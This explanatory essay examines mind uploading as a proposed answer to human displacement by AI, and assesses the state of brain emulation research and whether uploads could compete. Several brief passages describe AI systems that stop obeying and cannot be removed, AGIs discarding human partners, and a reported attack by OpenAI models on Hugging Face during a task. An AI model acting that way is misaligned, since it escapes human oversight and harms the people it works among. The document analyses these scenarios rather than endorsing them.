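# Uploading human minds to avoid displacement by AI: the proposal and its hazards

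## What is the proposal, and where did it come from?

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology for moving a person's mind from the brain into a computer. A machine would scan the structure of that person's brain, software would reproduce how it works, and the person, or a mind just like theirs, would live on in the software. Nobody has uploaded a human being, but the idea has had serious advocates since the 1980s, including roboticists, philosophers and the head of at least one AI company. Several of them want it because they expect machines to become better than people at almost everything, and they think people can keep their place only by becoming machines too. Humans and AIs would eventually be the same kind of mind. Most writers call this "the merge" or "merging", but *convergence* is a better word because people also use "merging" to mean brain implants or heavy dependence on chatbots.

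### The fear behind it

The proposal is a response to displacement, in which biological humans lose their income, power or existence to more capable machine minds. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes two ways this could happen. Both begin with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. In the slow version, employers replace workers wherever machines are cheaper, which AGI makes true of nearly every job. Institutions also hand over one decision after another until nobody can easily remove the machines, even if they have stopped obeying. In the fast version, someone finds a way to run AGI on far less hardware, or AGIs begin to design faster hardware or become good enough at rewriting their own software, and they soon become far more numerous or far more intelligent. Either version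 could happen even if the machines were only indifferent to human survival, not hostile.

Sotala and Yampolskiy dispute a familiar economic argument that AGIs would do better to trade with people than to harm them. The argument relies on the principle of comparative advantage, by which two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. They respond with the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of the British horse. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, as the internal combustion engine spread. All those horses could have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was too low to cover their feed. The trade argument also depends on the assumption that AGIs would lack the will or the opportunity to get rid of their human partners and trade with better ones.

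The fast version has a longer history. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any human would also be better than any human at designing machines, so it could design one smarter than itself, which could then do the same. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in 1983. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) reserves the word for Good's process but notes that others use it loosely for any technological change so rapid that its consequences become unpredictable. Company founders who announce that the singularity has begun may be using the word in this loose sense.

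Most of the responses that Sotala and Yampolskiy survey are meant to restrain or shape AI through regulation, confinement or the design of machines with the right values. Uploading is meant to enhance people instead. If people could improve themselves to match the machines, gains in machine capability would not in principle be a problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy judged uploading the most promising way to enhance human capabilities, though with many reservations, and they listed "merging with machines" among the five proposals they thought most worth pursuing in the medium term.

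### Uploading and its three routes

Chalmers, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, uses "emulation" to mean a simulation of a system's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce roughly how the system behaves. A whole brain emulation is an emulation of one particular brain. Uploading means making a whole brain emulation of a person with the aim that the person lives on in it. The resulting digital mind is called an upload, while "digital mind" covers any mind that runs on a computer, including an AI that engineers built from scratch. If a laboratory produced software that talked, remembered and joked exactly as one of its patients did, the engineering would have succeeded, but whether the patient had survived would still be an open question.

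There are three main routes, and Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his longer paper, describes each of them.

Many people expect *destructive scanning* to be the first method of uploading to become feasible. Technicians freeze the brain and scan it layer by layer, destroying it in the process. They record where the neurons and other relevant parts lie and how they connect, then load this data into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave.

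*Non-destructive copying* would leave the brain intact. It would require imaging the brain from outside, as functional magnetic resonance imaging does, but in enough detail to record the activity of single neurons and the synapses between them. Chalmers calls this "the holy grail" and adds that no such technology was on the horizon when he wrote.

*Gradual replacement* swaps the parts of a brain for artificial ones step by step while the person stays awake or alive. In the most discussed version, tiny robots enter the brain and each attach to a single neuron. The robot learns what the neuron connects to and how to imitate its behavior. Once the imitation is good enough, the robot takes the neuron's place, perhaps sending the processing by radio to an outside computer, and moves on to another. The procedure ends when no biological neurons are left.

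In one variation, a clinic would preserve a brain after death so that others could scan it decades later. Chalmers also considers rebuilding a person from records such as medical scans, genetic material, video, letters, and the testimony of friends.

The choice of route matters for someone worried about displacement. A person who undergoes destructive scanning survives only if the upload is the same person. Copying avoids that risk, but the original remains a biological human among faster minds, and now has a digital twin with better prospects. Gradual replacement seems to avoid both problems, and Chalmers considers it the safest form, but it requires machines that can work on individual neurons inside a living brain.

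### Implants, chatbots and successors

A brain implant reads signals from neurons or sends signals to them, while the brain stays where it is and goes on doing the thinking. Surgeons already treat Parkinson's patients with electrodes of this sort, and a related device, the cochlear implant, lets some deaf people hear. In January 2026 OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, its chief executive Sam Altman's brain-computer interface startup. A hostile blog post, *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), treats the deal as the commercial side of his talk about the merge. The company's name is an example of how implants get confused with uploading, since an interface of this kind does not upload anyone's mind.

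Heavy everyday reliance on AI is even further from uploading. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay may lose the ability to write one, but no part of the student's mind runs on the computer.

Advocates of uploading have a reason for not stopping at implants. Chalmers thinks that in the long run people could match nonbiological systems in speed and capacity only if they "dispense with our biological core entirely". Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly write that the biological part of a half-artificial brain would be its bottleneck. Implants might be a stage on the way to uploading, but success with them is some evidence that surgeons can connect brains to machines and very little evidence that anyone can do without a biological brain.

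Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, distinguishes people who hope to digitize their own minds from those with a related view, who would be content for autonomous AIs, quite distinct from us, to succeed humanity. Both groups look forward to a digital future, but only the first expects to live in it. The investor Peter Thiel belongs to neither group. He wants technology to transform people radically and make them immortal, but he said "I'd rather have my body" when uploading came up in a *New York Times* interview.

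### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented uploading as an answer to displacement in the 1980s, and later versions of the proposal mostly follow his. In *After Life*, an article he adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) starts with evolution, describing genes as a store of what billions of years of blind trial and error have discovered. Nervous systems that can learn also store information, in the connections between cells, and Moravec counts learning as a faster kind of evolution. He considers culture faster still, especially since printing. Machines come next, and in the book he pictures a "postbiological" world in which the human race finds itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, from 1995, he predicted that robots would pass through four generations of about a decade each, starting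 in 2000, and would surpass humanity "in mind and body" in about fifty years.

Moravec was cheerful about machines overtaking humans because he thought people could join them by uploading. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he calls uploading a solution to "the annoying certainty that we will be overtaken in every area" by superintelligent machines. The prospect of missing "all the really interesting developments" bothers him in that essay, and he hardly mentions poverty or death at the hands of machines.

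The essay describes one of the best-known versions of gradual replacement. The patient is awake with their skull open. A robot surgeon studies a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that models it, and connects the program to the surrounding tissue through tiny relays. The patient uses a button to switch back and forth between the neurons and the program, and should notice no difference. The surgeon then removes the clump and moves on to the next, until the skull is empty and the patient is running on the machine beside the table, without having lost their train of thought. Moravec also offers a single scan of the whole brain as an alternative "for the squeamish".

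The new mind can then speed itself up to think a thousand times faster. It can also keep backups, travel by laser, edit itself, run as several copies and exchange memories with other minds. In Moravec's account, people would take in so many of other people's skills and memories that "the very concept of you will become fuzzy", and large communal egos would replace individuals. His version therefore already includes convergence, well past the point at which most people would recognize themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he also did not think uploading alone would keep people competitive, because uploads would lag behind native digital minds unless they made themselves radically non-human.

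The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the book's two best-known dates, human-level AI around 2029 and an effective merging of humans and computers around 2045. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Kurzweil expects people to get there in stages, starting with brain-computer interfaces, then microscopic robots that enhance intelligence from inside the brain, and finally full uploading and a radical increase in intelligence. He grants that connecting brains directly to computers would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades, so the sequence has to end in uploading.

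If, as Kurzweil predicts, AI reaches the human level in 2029 and the merging happens in 2045, biological humans will spend sixteen years alongside machines that begin as their equals and end up far more capable. Full uploading would not protect people during those years. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes Kurzweil as saying that anyone who declines to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate."

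### Chalmers's four outcomes

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, stated the proposal most carefully. In a 2010 paper, he asks what place would remain for people in a world with superintelligence, which he defines as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He sees four possibilities: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

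Chalmers thinks the case against extinction needs no explanation. Under isolation, people and machines go on existing with little or no contact, perhaps because one side has moved into a virtual world. He compares this to a country that cuts itself off from progress elsewhere, and expects that many would find it unattractive. Under inferiority, people and machines share a world and people are the lesser party. He thinks this may not even be workable, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster, and that it could deprive human lives of significance. Inferiority looks better to him if the machines care about human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer. The remaining option is integration, where "we become superintelligent systems ourselves", either by enhancing our brains or by emulating them and enhancing the emulations.

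Chalmers argues here by elimination, from what he calls a self-interested standpoint, ranking the outcomes by how good they would be for the people in them. The argument can't show that integration is available. The ranking is also disputable, especially in where it places inferiority. The economist Robin Hanson, as summarized by Sotala and Yampolskiy, thinks that people could live with a small share of the world's wealth while AGIs held the rest, much as retired people keep their savings and the young do not band together to take them. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that such an arrangement would last. But someone who would be happy with it, and trusts it to last, has no reason yet to upload.

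Chalmers also leaves the order of events open. Enhanced humans might be the first superhuman intelligences, or machines might come first and then help people catch up, perhaps because their designers had made them value human enhancement. Uploading rescues people from hostile or indifferent AI only in the first case. In the second, people have already survived the dangerous period with their biological brains by building benevolent machines, and uploading is a benefit they receive afterwards.

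Chalmers could leave this open in 2010 because he thought there was time. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Torres wrote in July 2026 that the chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all expected superintelligence within five years. Company heads have reasons to talk up their products, but even a heavily discounted version of their forecast leaves much less time than Chalmers assumed.

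The paper drew 26 commentaries in a journal symposium. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered those that had engaged with it in detail. He said he would gladly accept gradual replacement if the alternative were life in an ever slower biological body, but would hesitate to undergo destructive scanning.

### Musk and Altman

Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI and has warned about the risks of AI for years. In July 2026 he wrote on X that "We are in the Singularity", in reply to a post about recent advances that included an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the attack did not prove this, because the models were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. Musk also claims, according to Torres, that biological intelligence will soon make up less than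 1 percent of all the intelligence on Earth. Both remarks are about how far machines will surpass people, not about scanning brains. As a remedy, Musk has invested in Neuralink, a company that makes implants.

Torres quotes Sam Altman telling *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge "is we get our brains uploaded into the cloud. I'd love that." Altman has also signed up with a startup called Nectome to preserve his brain when he dies so that someone can upload it later.

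Altman makes his fullest argument in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. Most guesses in Silicon Valley at the time were that humans and machines would merge between 2025 and 2075, but Altman argues that the merge has already started, since phones, social media feeds and search engines steer what people do and think. He doubts that anyone can stop it. His central claim is that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". He argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so people should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else." Otherwise, humanity may turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system) and fade into a side branch of evolution.

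Altman's post names two forms of merging, electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot, and does not propose uploading. It also gives no argument that being one species would make the members one team. Humans are already a single species and have fought each other throughout their history, so likeness alone has not been enough to prevent conflict.

Eight years later, in a June 2025 post called *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that "the merge happens slowly" and imagines that high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces might arrive by about 2035. He expects many people to go on living much as they do now, while "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'". He now treats the merge as a personal choice and no longer presents it as the way to avoid a war between species. For safety, he relies instead on solving the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably pursue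 what people collectively want over the long term) and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. In July he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

Some people still make the older argument. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, for instance, says it is hard to see how people will keep their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", and cites Altman's post in support.

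### Torres's criticism

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies ideas about human extinction, attacked the whole program in *The Nation* in July 2026. Torres asks who will own the computers that run digital minds and who will get a place on them, and answers that the rich will keep the places for themselves. Torres classes uploads as a new species, "digital posthumans", because they would have no bodies, swap memories at will and blur into one another. Torres says the technology industry means to bring about the change "whether you and I want this or not."

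Torres also holds that the merge is already under way in ordinary life, as people hand over their thinking, friendships and work to AI. As part of the evidence, Torres asked a class of 350 students for a show of hands on whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to produce an entire assignment. Two-thirds said yes, but a few well-known cases could produce that result. Relying on a chatbot also doesn't move anyone toward being a digital mind, and Torres concedes that the harm of losing access would be reversible. Torres's more interesting claim is that this reliance gets people used to the idea of a digital world, so they will object less when someone proposes to digitize them. That may be true, but supporting it would take evidence about how attitudes change, and the article offers only figures on use.

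The questions about ownership and access are much harder to dismiss. An upload needs hardware to run, and somebody will own that hardware. The claim that only billionaires will get access is a guess about motives, but Altman's 2017 reasoning may support the worry more than he intended. If conflict arises whenever two kinds of mind want the same thing, a merge that only some people join doesn't remove it, because there are still two kinds of mind, and the people who stayed biological are on the weaker side.

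### The argument in five premises

Put together from these sources, the case for convergence runs as follows.

1. AI will outcompete biological humans, who will lose their income, their power or their existence if they stay as they are.
2. Scientists will be able to upload people before that happens.
3. Uploads can keep pace with AI, and being the same kind of mind as the AIs protects them.
4. Humanity survives the change, and so does each individual who uploads.
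5. People can bring the change about without wronging holdouts (those who could upload and refuse) and without giving the future to the early uploaders, the first person or small group to go through.

If all five hold, humans can escape displacement by becoming digital minds, and they may permissibly do so.

None of the main advocates makes the whole argument. Moravec is confident that machines will overtake people and that a person can survive the transfer, but he doubts that uploads will keep up. Chalmers wants to be the machines' peer but is unsure whether he would survive the fastest ways of becoming one. Altman suggested in 2017 that people and machines would be more likely to live in peace if they were alike. The advocates pay the least attention to the fifth premise, though Altman did call for worldwide coordination.

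The outcome depends on which premise is false. If uploading comes too late, or uploads can't compete, people don't escape displacement, and biological humans are no better off for having tried. If only the fourth premise is false, the plan appears to succeed because the digital minds flourish, but the people who hoped to live on as those minds are dead, or humanity is gone. If only the fifth is false, uploading protects some people but harms the rest.

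They also conflict with one another. Faster AI progress strengthens the motive to upload but leaves less time to learn how. As the prospects of people who stay biological get worse, it also becomes harder to say that someone who agrees to upload has chosen freely.

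## Could brain emulation arrive before AI displaces people?

The plan works only if someone emulates a human brain before AI displaces the people who would want to be uploaded. So far, nobody has finished emulating even a worm. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

The survey distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at whatever level of detail its builders choose. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary didn't mention, it would probably invent a memory. An emulation of the writer would remember the event or report that the memory was gone.

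### What an emulation needs

Emulating a brain first requires a map of its wiring, called a connectome. Neuroscientists make this map by destructive scanning, cutting a chemically fixed brain into slices tens of nanometers thick and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

The second is recordings from living neurons. A map shows which neurons connect, but not how often a neuron fires or how strongly it drives the next one. Researchers get this information by inserting electrodes or by altering an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active.

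The third is enough computing power to run the result. The figures that Zanichelli and colleagues give suggest a different bottleneck for different animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recordings at single-neuron detail | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, from several animals | About half the neurons at once | Recordings |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | Wiring, for now |
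| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Part of the brain | Recordings |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter, about 0.2% of the brain | Up to one million neurons | Wiring and recordings |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimeter, with 104 cells fully checked | About 100 neurons from one probe | Wiring and recordings |

Computing power is the smallest of the three problems. A single graphics chip can already run a model of an insect's whole nervous system. For a human brain, the best estimate comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong. The AI model Claude helped write it and drafted most of the appendices, so the numbers are rough. The memo estimates that one emulation at human speed would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because the state of all the synapses (the connections between neurons) takes up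 three to five petabytes of memory. That looks a little low. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so three petabytes would fill about 37,500 of them without compression. But *AI 2027*, the forecast that the memo relies on, puts the world's stock at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, which would be enough for the first human emulation on either figure. The website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report* (2025) names data as the bottleneck, not hardware or algorithms.

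### The worm and the fly

Biologists published the roundworm's wiring in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand. Forty years later there is still no complete emulation, mainly because the wiring alone isn't enough to predict what the worm will do. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also influence each other by releasing chemicals outside the synapses. No worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, the largest family of these chemicals.

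The most advanced worm model is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and a body, which crawls in a realistic zigzag toward a chemical source. Its makers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and inferred the properties of the rest from their functional groups. The model cannot learn, and it does not represent any particular worm. The second limitation matters for uploading because up to half of the synapses can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

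Fly researchers have gone further. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the survey, led a team that turned the wiring map of an adult female fly's brain into a running model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. The map supplies the number of synapses between any two neurons, and the chemical that a neuron is thought to release determines whether it excites or inhibits its neighbors. The team had only one number left to adjust, the strength per synapse, and set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors drove a motor neuron that extends the feeding tube to about 80 percent of its maximum firing rate.

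With that one setting, the model's predictions matched experiments on real flies in 91 percent of 164 cases. This is strong evidence that wiring carries much of the information about what a circuit does. But the tests mostly concerned feeding and antennal grooming, which biologists already understood well.

The model's neurons also stay silent until stimulated, whereas real ones fire all the time. It ignores direct electrical links between neurons and treats chemicals like dopamine as simply exciting neurons. Its connections have fixed strengths, so it can't form a memory. The tests also didn't look at differences between individuals. Even genetically identical flies differ in habits that last for days, such as a tendency to turn left, and an upload would have to preserve a person's equivalent of those habits.

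The fly brain model also has no body. Another group, led by Vaxenburg, built a simulated fly body that walks and flies like a real one, but it is controlled by an artificial neural network trained on recordings of flies rather than a model of a fly's brain.

According to the survey, faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons are increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

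### From a fly to a human

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's 140,000. The gap is even larger for scanning, because a microscope has to cover the brain's volume and each human neuron takes up much more room. A fly's brain occupies about 0.04 cubic millimeters and a human's about 1.2 million, so a human brain has about 30 million times as much tissue to slice and photograph.

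The mouse lies between them, with about 500 times as many neurons as the fly. In the biggest project so far, the MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse for close to 20 hours, then mapped a cubic millimeter of the same animal's cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Emulation requires both kinds of data from one animal, which is a rare combination. But by January 2025, people had checked only about 1,700 of the long fibers that carry signals out of the neurons.

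Checking the tracing of neurons has been the main expense. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that correcting the tracing by hand would add $7 billion to $21 billion. The cost is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each finished neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But even at $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

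Researchers can take as long as they need to map a preserved brain, but they have to record neural activity in a living one. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can pick out single neurons only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimeters of a mouse's brain. In people, researchers can't ethically use the genetic methods that make neurons glow, and they rely on electrodes during surgery or in clinical trials. According to the survey, anyone is unlikely to record a whole mammalian brain in the foreseeable future. The survey proposes instead to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behavior, and then to apply those rules to a map of a larger brain. Nobody knows whether rules learned from flies and fish will be good enough for that.

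Learning is even harder to emulate. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, a process biologists understand fairly well. Over hours, synapses grow stronger or weaker, and over days and weeks the brain forms new ones and removes others. To find the rules for these changes, researchers would need to follow the same synapses over time, but the imaging methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. The memo's author expects that an emulation without such rules would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but never form a new memory. If the rules were slightly wrong, the emulation might resemble the original person after years on a drug that altered their moods and personality.

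Researchers don't agree on how much of this an emulation has to get right to be "good enough," according to a scientist who spoke to MIT's McGovern Institute.

### Which will come first?

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons doubts that anyone will emulate a human brain within a few years but finds it plausible within his readers' lifetimes, "likely in the next few decades." The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar date, "likely a few decades away". The two forecasts are hardly independent, since Schons led the survey and one of its other authors works at the Allen Institute. People who work on a technology also tend to be hopeful about it. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain, and the European Union later included related goals in its Human Brain Project, with about €1 billion over a decade. According to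 the State of Brain Emulation Report website, several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

Forecasts for AI are mostly shorter than those for emulation. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The company heads whom Torres cited expect superintelligence within five years. If any of them is right, human emulation will come too late, perhaps by decades. The two ranges overlap only if AGI takes until about mid-century, and someone who expects that has much less reason to rule out uploading.

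Under the slow version of displacement, emulation could arrive after AGI and still be in time. Employers and institutions would take years to hand everything over, and AGI could help finish the science in the meantime. The memo estimates that if AGI arrived tomorrow, emulation would take about six months, provided everything went right the first time, and quite possibly more than a year.

Much of that time would go to steps that intelligence can't speed up. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature enough for experiments. Chemically preparing a brain takes several weeks. Because scanning destroys the brain, a careful team would want to emulate at least one whole mouse first, in case its method missed something important. The human scan would need about 16,000 microscopes running for a year. The author bases this number on a technique that swells tissue until ordinary microscopes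 can see synapses. One such microscope imaged 0.001 cubic millimeters in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 years of microscope time, but the author assumes that engineers could make the imaging 56 times faster. Faster microscopes exist, but not yet with the necessary resolution.

A year might be soon enough if displacement is slow. But people would then depend on AGIs still following instructions, and on whoever controlled those AGIs wanting to use them for uploading. If machines became far more capable than people soon after AGI, a year would be too long.

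### Freeman's proposal

Isaak Freeman, a former doctoral student at MIT and another of the survey's authors, wants a large emulation program anyway. Machine Heart's *Can We Outsmart AI by Uploading Our Minds* summarizes his argument that AI is advancing too fast for biological humans to keep up and that uploading is the only workable way out. He estimates that tens of thousands of H100s could simulate a human brain within a decade, close to the memo's figure. But he concedes that collecting the data, moving it in and out of memory fast enough and connecting so many chips would take several decades and many billions of dollars.

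Those dates are consistent only if the first refers to computing and the second to everything else. On that reading, Freeman's schedule is too slow to beat the AI he is worried about unless AI also speeds up emulation. He is counting on that, and there is some evidence for it. In 2018, a person took more than 11 hours on average to reconstruct a fly neuron. By 2021, better software did most of the tracing, and people needed about 19 minutes to check each neuron. Google Research has since released an AI tool that automatically proofreads reconstructions of brain tissue.

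So far AI has helped most with images that laboratories had already collected. It has done less for the shortage of recordings, and it can't make neurons mature faster. An AI that could do decades of neuroscience in a year or two would probably be AGI, or very close to it, and uploading was supposed to be ready before AGI.

The memo's author doubts that more money would speed up emulation much at the scale people usually discuss. Assuming emulation comes after AGI in any case, the author guesses that spending $1 billion on it before AGI would bring the first human emulation forward by about half a month, because AGI would soon redo most of the work. The author accepts that hundreds of billions of dollars, the amount now going into AI, would change the dates meaningfully, but thinks nobody is likely to spend that much on emulation in time.

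### Could the research make things worse?

A more serious objection is that a program like Freeman's could speed up AI before it produced a single upload. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this at length. Its author thinks a finished human emulation would be very good news, since it might be able to stop dangerous AI. But researchers will first spend years with partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how a single neuron changes over time. These would contain some of what makes human brains so capable, and AI developers could use it. The author guesses that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would do harm, and that a project that makes any progress will most likely end up in that range.

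The essay adds that teams will be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning. If nobody can work out how a neuron learns, a team can train a substitute that does the job about as well. The result might act like a human for half a minute, then become less and less human as its inhuman learning rules took effect. That would be a new kind of AI with some human parts, and the main reason to trust an emulation, that it is a copy of a person, would no longer apply. The author admits that they are not an expert in neuroscience and formed these opinions recently.

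The standard reply is that copying a brain doesn't require understanding it, just as a photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its owner can't read. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Anders Sandberg, a longtime researcher on the subject, describes automatically scanning a brain, decoding the relevant circuits and generating a program that matches the brain's functions one to one. The careers advice organization 80,000 Hours similarly suggests in *Whole brain emulation* that scanning and simulation are likely to be the limit, rather than knowledge of neuroscience. If so, a project could succeed without learning the principles that an AI company would want.

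The reply concerns maps of the brain's wiring, and for those it is fairly convincing. The essay partly accepts it on that point, and cites a 2023 post by Byrnes arguing that work on connectomes is good for safety. But the worm shows that a map alone isn't enough to run an emulation, which also needs the rules by which neurons behave and change. These include the rules for learning, which an uploaded person could not do without and which AI developers would most like to have. 80,000 Hours also concedes that the data could teach researchers enough to build AI loosely modeled on the brain, a kind that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers less safe than others.

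How much this matters depends on what neuroscience still has to offer AI. The memo's author thinks it has very little, and estimates that putting $100 million into emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. Freeman has a much larger program in mind, and the estimate is of little use for predicting what would happen if one of its teams discovered how the brain learns. The risk looks minor for a small mapping project, but it grows with a project's chances of success.

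### What a pause would change

Uploading has its best chance if governments pause AI development. The memo's author considers this possibility the strongest reason to fund emulation research, but gives only about a 1 percent chance that countries will agree to a pause and emulations will prove useful.

Suppose the pause begins when AI is already good enough to help finish an emulation in 12 months, and the pause has the same chance of collapsing each month. If it lasts 12 months on average, it has about a 37 percent chance of lasting long enough. Extending the pause would raise this chance far more than doing research beforehand. In the memo's model, a head start of Δ months on a job that takes T months raises the chance of finishing in time by at most Δ/(eT), where e is about 2.718. The author expects $100 million of early research to save 0.3 months, which would raise the chance by less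 than one percentage point.

A pause that began today would have to last for the decades that Schons and the Allen Institute expect. If pauses had an average length of ten years, with the same constant risk of collapse, this one would have about a 5 percent chance of lasting thirty. A pause that covered software for tracing neurons would slow emulation as well as AI, but exempting brain research would leave open the route to AI that the essay's author fears. If governments did hold AI back for thirty years, AI would not be displacing people in the meantime, and many of them might prefer extending the pause to being uploaded.

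## Would uploaded people keep pace with AI and still be human?

Even if scientists learn to upload people in time, the proposal still depends on its third premise, that uploads can keep pace with AI and that being the same kind of mind as the AIs protects them. Both claims are doubtful, and the changes that would help uploads keep pace might leave very little of the person who wanted protection.

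### What an upload gains and what it keeps

Speed, copying, backups and self-editing would give an upload large advantages over the person it came from. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagines a mind that does a year of thinking in one second. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe uploads rewriting their own code or taking simulated drugs. An upload could test each change on a copy first and restore the copy to its earlier state if the change went wrong.

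Most of these are advantages only over biological people. An AI can also copy itself and run on faster hardware, so an upload gains no advantage over it by doing the same. Competition between two digital minds depends on how much useful work each gets out of the same chips, and the upload starts at a large disadvantage. An emulation has to reproduce the fine detail of a brain, while engineers can design an AGI around whatever principles require the least computation.

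If an upload needs 20,000 chips, as estimated in the LessWrong memo, and each chip rents for $2 an hour, an hour of the upload's work would cost $40,000. An AI that could do the same job on 100 chips would cost $200 an hour. Chips will get cheaper, but that would lower both costs in proportion, so the upload would still cost 200 times as much as the AI.

An upload also needs a simulated body and surroundings. Moravec writes that people in a sensory deprivation tank start to hallucinate after about twelve hours, and he expects an uploaded mind to do badly without any senses. He estimates that a human mind would fit into less than 10¹⁵ bits of storage, but that its body and immediate surroundings might take a thousand times as much. His figure for the mind is probably too low, since the memo's estimate for the synapses alone is at least 24 times larger. Still, an AI that never had a body could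 do without the storage for a body and surroundings.

Uploads might close the gap if they could edit themselves to be much more efficient. Sotala and Yampolskiy are doubtful, because brains did not evolve to be easy to modify and it may be hard to find changes that improve them drastically. They contrast this with traditionally programmed AGI, which engineers must be able to modify to manage the project at all.

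That contrast was stronger in 2015 than it is now. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from data, and their developers often can't tell what a given connection does. But developers can train a new network with a different design and discard it if it turns out worse. Someone improving an upload has to preserve the same person, and the failed versions may have been people too.

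### Horses, cars and hybrids

*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarizes a workshop at which Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organizations that study risks to humanity, questioned whether emulation was a practical way to keep up with AI. He said little could have been done to help horses compete with cars. Unlike Clark's example of the British horse, which was about wages, Tallinn's comparison is about enhancement. Better feed and careful breeding can improve a horse, but cars aren't bound by the limits of a horse's body.

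The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison, which Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat. It is much easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers while keeping it healthy. Yudkowsky was arguing that AGI would be easier to build than uploads, but the comparison applies at least as well to upgrading an existing upload.

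Unlike horses and birds, uploads could replace any part of themselves. A horse with wheels for legs and an engine for a heart would keep up with cars but would hardly be a horse. Similarly, an upload that replaced enough of itself to keep pace with AI might hardly be human.

In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who directed a project in China to build an artificial brain, estimates that a human brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits per second. He gets this figure by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections each and ten signals a second. He calculates that a handheld machine storing one bit on each atom could process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second. If someone joined that machine to their brain, the brain would do one part in a trillion trillion of the processing. Sotala and Yampolskiy report his argument that the human part of such a hybrid would be insignificant, and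 that the whole would barely differ from a pure AGI.

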